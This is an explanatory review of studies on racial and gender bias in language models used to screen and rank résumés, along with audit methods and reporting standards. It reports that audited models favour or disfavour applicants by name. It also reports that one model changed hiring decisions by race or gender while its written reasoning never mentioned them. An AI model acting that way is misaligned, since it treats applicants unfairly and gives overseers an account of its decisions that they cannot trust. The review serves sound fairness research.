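A test that uses the words *black* and *white* can give a very different result from one that uses names. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the additional training meant to make a model helpful and inoffensive. After alignment, the model agreed with statements linking *black* to negative ideas 8.1% of the time, down from 49.6%. But when it had to match *black* and *white* with other words, its share of stereotypical answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

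With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave stereotypical answers only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned against the stereotypes. Sun and colleagues examined a smaller Llama model and found that, after alignment, it mostly represented *black* and *white* as colours unless the context was clearly about race. They suggest that its training to avoid racial stereotypes therefore did not take effect. When they inserted activations (the vectors inside a model) from a prompt explicitly about race, stereotypical answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

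Scores can also change when a model reasons step by step before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier study:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
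| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The link between gendered names and career or family words showed one of the largest drops. The OpenAI result compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of it. The Claude result is easier to interpret because only a setting changed. A bias score for Claude would mean little unless the setting is reported with it.

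### Ranking résumés by their vectors

Some software compares résumés with job descriptions by cosine similarity, much as WEAT compares names with attribute words. That similarity directly determines who makes the shortlist.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models that turn a whole document into one vector. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They checked whether the résumés closest to each job description included each group equally often.

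The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men's names were at a disadvantage in every test. These percentages measure how often a significant difference appeared, not how much a name would lower an applicant's chances.

Word frequency affected these results, as it affects WEAT. For one set of names, Wilson and Caliskan matched the two groups' shares of the US population by choosing White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names. Matching the names differently could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the document, increased the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%.

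### Hiring audits that disagree

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the first name and surname were typical of Black or White Americans. The table shows the gap in invitation rates for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White names.

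| Model | Released | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applicants in 5.8% of pairs. It invited only the White applicant in 953 of these pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the twelve other models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

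Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after alignment. They also asked about each applicant separately, and GPT-4 had shown less bias on that type of question.

In contrast, an audit of salary estimates found a gender gap favoring men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions.

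The men's and women's versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. For example, a man might be described as *decisive* and a woman as *empathetic*. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four models on 300 résumés that used the same descriptions for both genders. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

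They also checked whether models recognized the groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the White versions as intended only 8% of the time, and otherwise usually answered that they couldn't tell. A model may treat two groups equally because it has not recognized one of them, so an audit that finds no racial gap should include a check like this.

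Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a study of Indian interview transcripts in which names associated with different genders, castes and regions had no significant effect. The direction of bias seems to depend on the model, the task and the names, so no single audit can show whether language models in general favour one group.

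### Changes that any new name would cause

Changing a name also changes a document's spelling and how a model splits the text into pieces. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) measured how such changes affect a search model that scores professional profiles against queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" In a small comparison, changing the name altered the score by 11.4% on average, inserting an invented string of letters altered it by 13.7%, and changing a number altered it by 1.5%. The model was therefore about as sensitive to meaningless strings as to names.

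In the main experiment, Kong made 55,440 name swaps and tested whether the effect of one name could be predicted from the other 59. For the query's function words, such as *who* and *is*, race and gender labels explained about 11% of the variation between names, and short sequences of letters explained about 13%. Since spelling and group membership are related, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Kong also points out that the swaps reuse the same 60 names and 14 profiles, so they provide far fewer than 55,440 independent pieces of evidence.

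One remedy is to swap names within a group as well as between groups. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) does this with names matched for frequency, and also tests the effects of swapping characters and altering line breaks. If replacing *Emily* with *Anne* changes a model's assessment of a résumé as much as replacing *Emily* with *Lakisha* does, race is probably not the reason for the change.

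Résumés without names can serve as another baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name than when it had no name. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and preferences based on the order of the candidates were as large as the demographic effects under study.

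### Removing race and gender directions inside a model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that seem fair remain so when the prompt resembles real hiring. All the prompts included instructions to avoid bias. With simple prompts, gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the prompts also included details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

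The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks next edited four open models: two versions of Gemma-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral Small. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, then scaled the whole vector to length 1 to get a race direction, *u*. They found a gender direction in the same way. For each direction, they changed every activation *v* to

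$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. If prompts about Black people average 5 along the race direction and prompts about White people average 1, every activation gets the value 3. This resembles debiasing by projection, which would set the value to 0. Setting it to 0 badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because 0 was far from the values they normally use.

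After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in the smallest model.

The evidence is stronger than a low bias score on the words used for debiasing, because the researchers derived the directions from a separate set of artificial prompts and tested them on real résumés. The edit also worked on résumés that had no name but mentioned an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black institutions.

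These results do not contradict Gonen and Goldberg, who found that removing a gender direction left most of the gender information in static vectors. The edited models probably also keep some information about race. Because *u* is calculated by dividing by standard deviations, removing it does not usually make the two groups' averages equal. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then *u* is about (0.89, 0.45), and the edit leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4), which a linear classifier could still use to detect race.

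Karvonen and Marks did not aim to erase race and gender completely. They note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving, for example. Removing a direction can therefore leave information about race and gender in the model and still nearly eliminate a gap in one kind of decision. Their tests covered only Black and White applicants, men and women, and yes-or-no hiring decisions, so the edit might not work as well elsewhere. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed model do not have.

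Sun and colleagues had reduced bias by adding information about race rather than removing it. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the ambiguity of the word *black* may explain the contrast. Still, removing information about race from a model may not lower every bias score.

### Auditing who gets selected

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits measure outcomes. The auditor calculates the share of each group the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 15% of White applicants and 12% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8.

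This ratio can make a name-swap result easier to judge, because the same gap matters much more when a tool selects few people. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.12 percentage points for GPT-3.5. A gap of that size gives a ratio of 0.96 if the tool selects 60% of the favoured group, but 0.79 if it selects only 10%.

Selection rates can also reveal problems that name swaps miss. If a tool marks down résumés that mention a women's college, changing Mary to John will not reveal it, but fewer women will be selected. However, a difference in selection rates does not show its cause, since the groups may have applied for different jobs or have different qualifications. *PopResume* (2026) points out that legal liability depends on how a disparity arises, and proposes separating differences due to job-related qualifications from those due to proxies for race or gender.

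In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) noted that few laws require such audits. Courts may also examine outcomes. According to Gao and colleagues, a US federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

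### What a bias report needs to state

Suppose a company announces that debiasing has lowered the racial WEAT score of its résumé-ranking model from 1.4 to 0.1. To judge that claim, a reader first needs the full lists of names and attribute words, how common each name is, and the gap before division by the standard deviation. If the company used prompts instead of WEAT, it should report their exact wording, the model version, and whether the model reasoned before answering. The margin of error should reflect the number of different names, since running the same 20 names through thousands of prompts reveals little about other names.

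The report should also state which words and names the company used for debiasing. The company should repeat the test on names it held back from debiasing, preferably hundreds, and on other signs of race, such as colleges and clubs.

The report should include a recovery test for race, using names matched for frequency and nonlinear classifiers. It should give the classifiers' accuracy before and after debiasing, for all applicants and within each occupation. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model, so its developer would have to run it or give an auditor access.

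Finally, the company should test the tool's decisions, using the prompts, job descriptions and cut-offs that its customers use. It should swap names between groups and within them, vary the order of the candidates, and report each group's selection rate as well as the gap between groups. If the tool both scores applicants one at a time and compares them with each other, the company should test each method separately.
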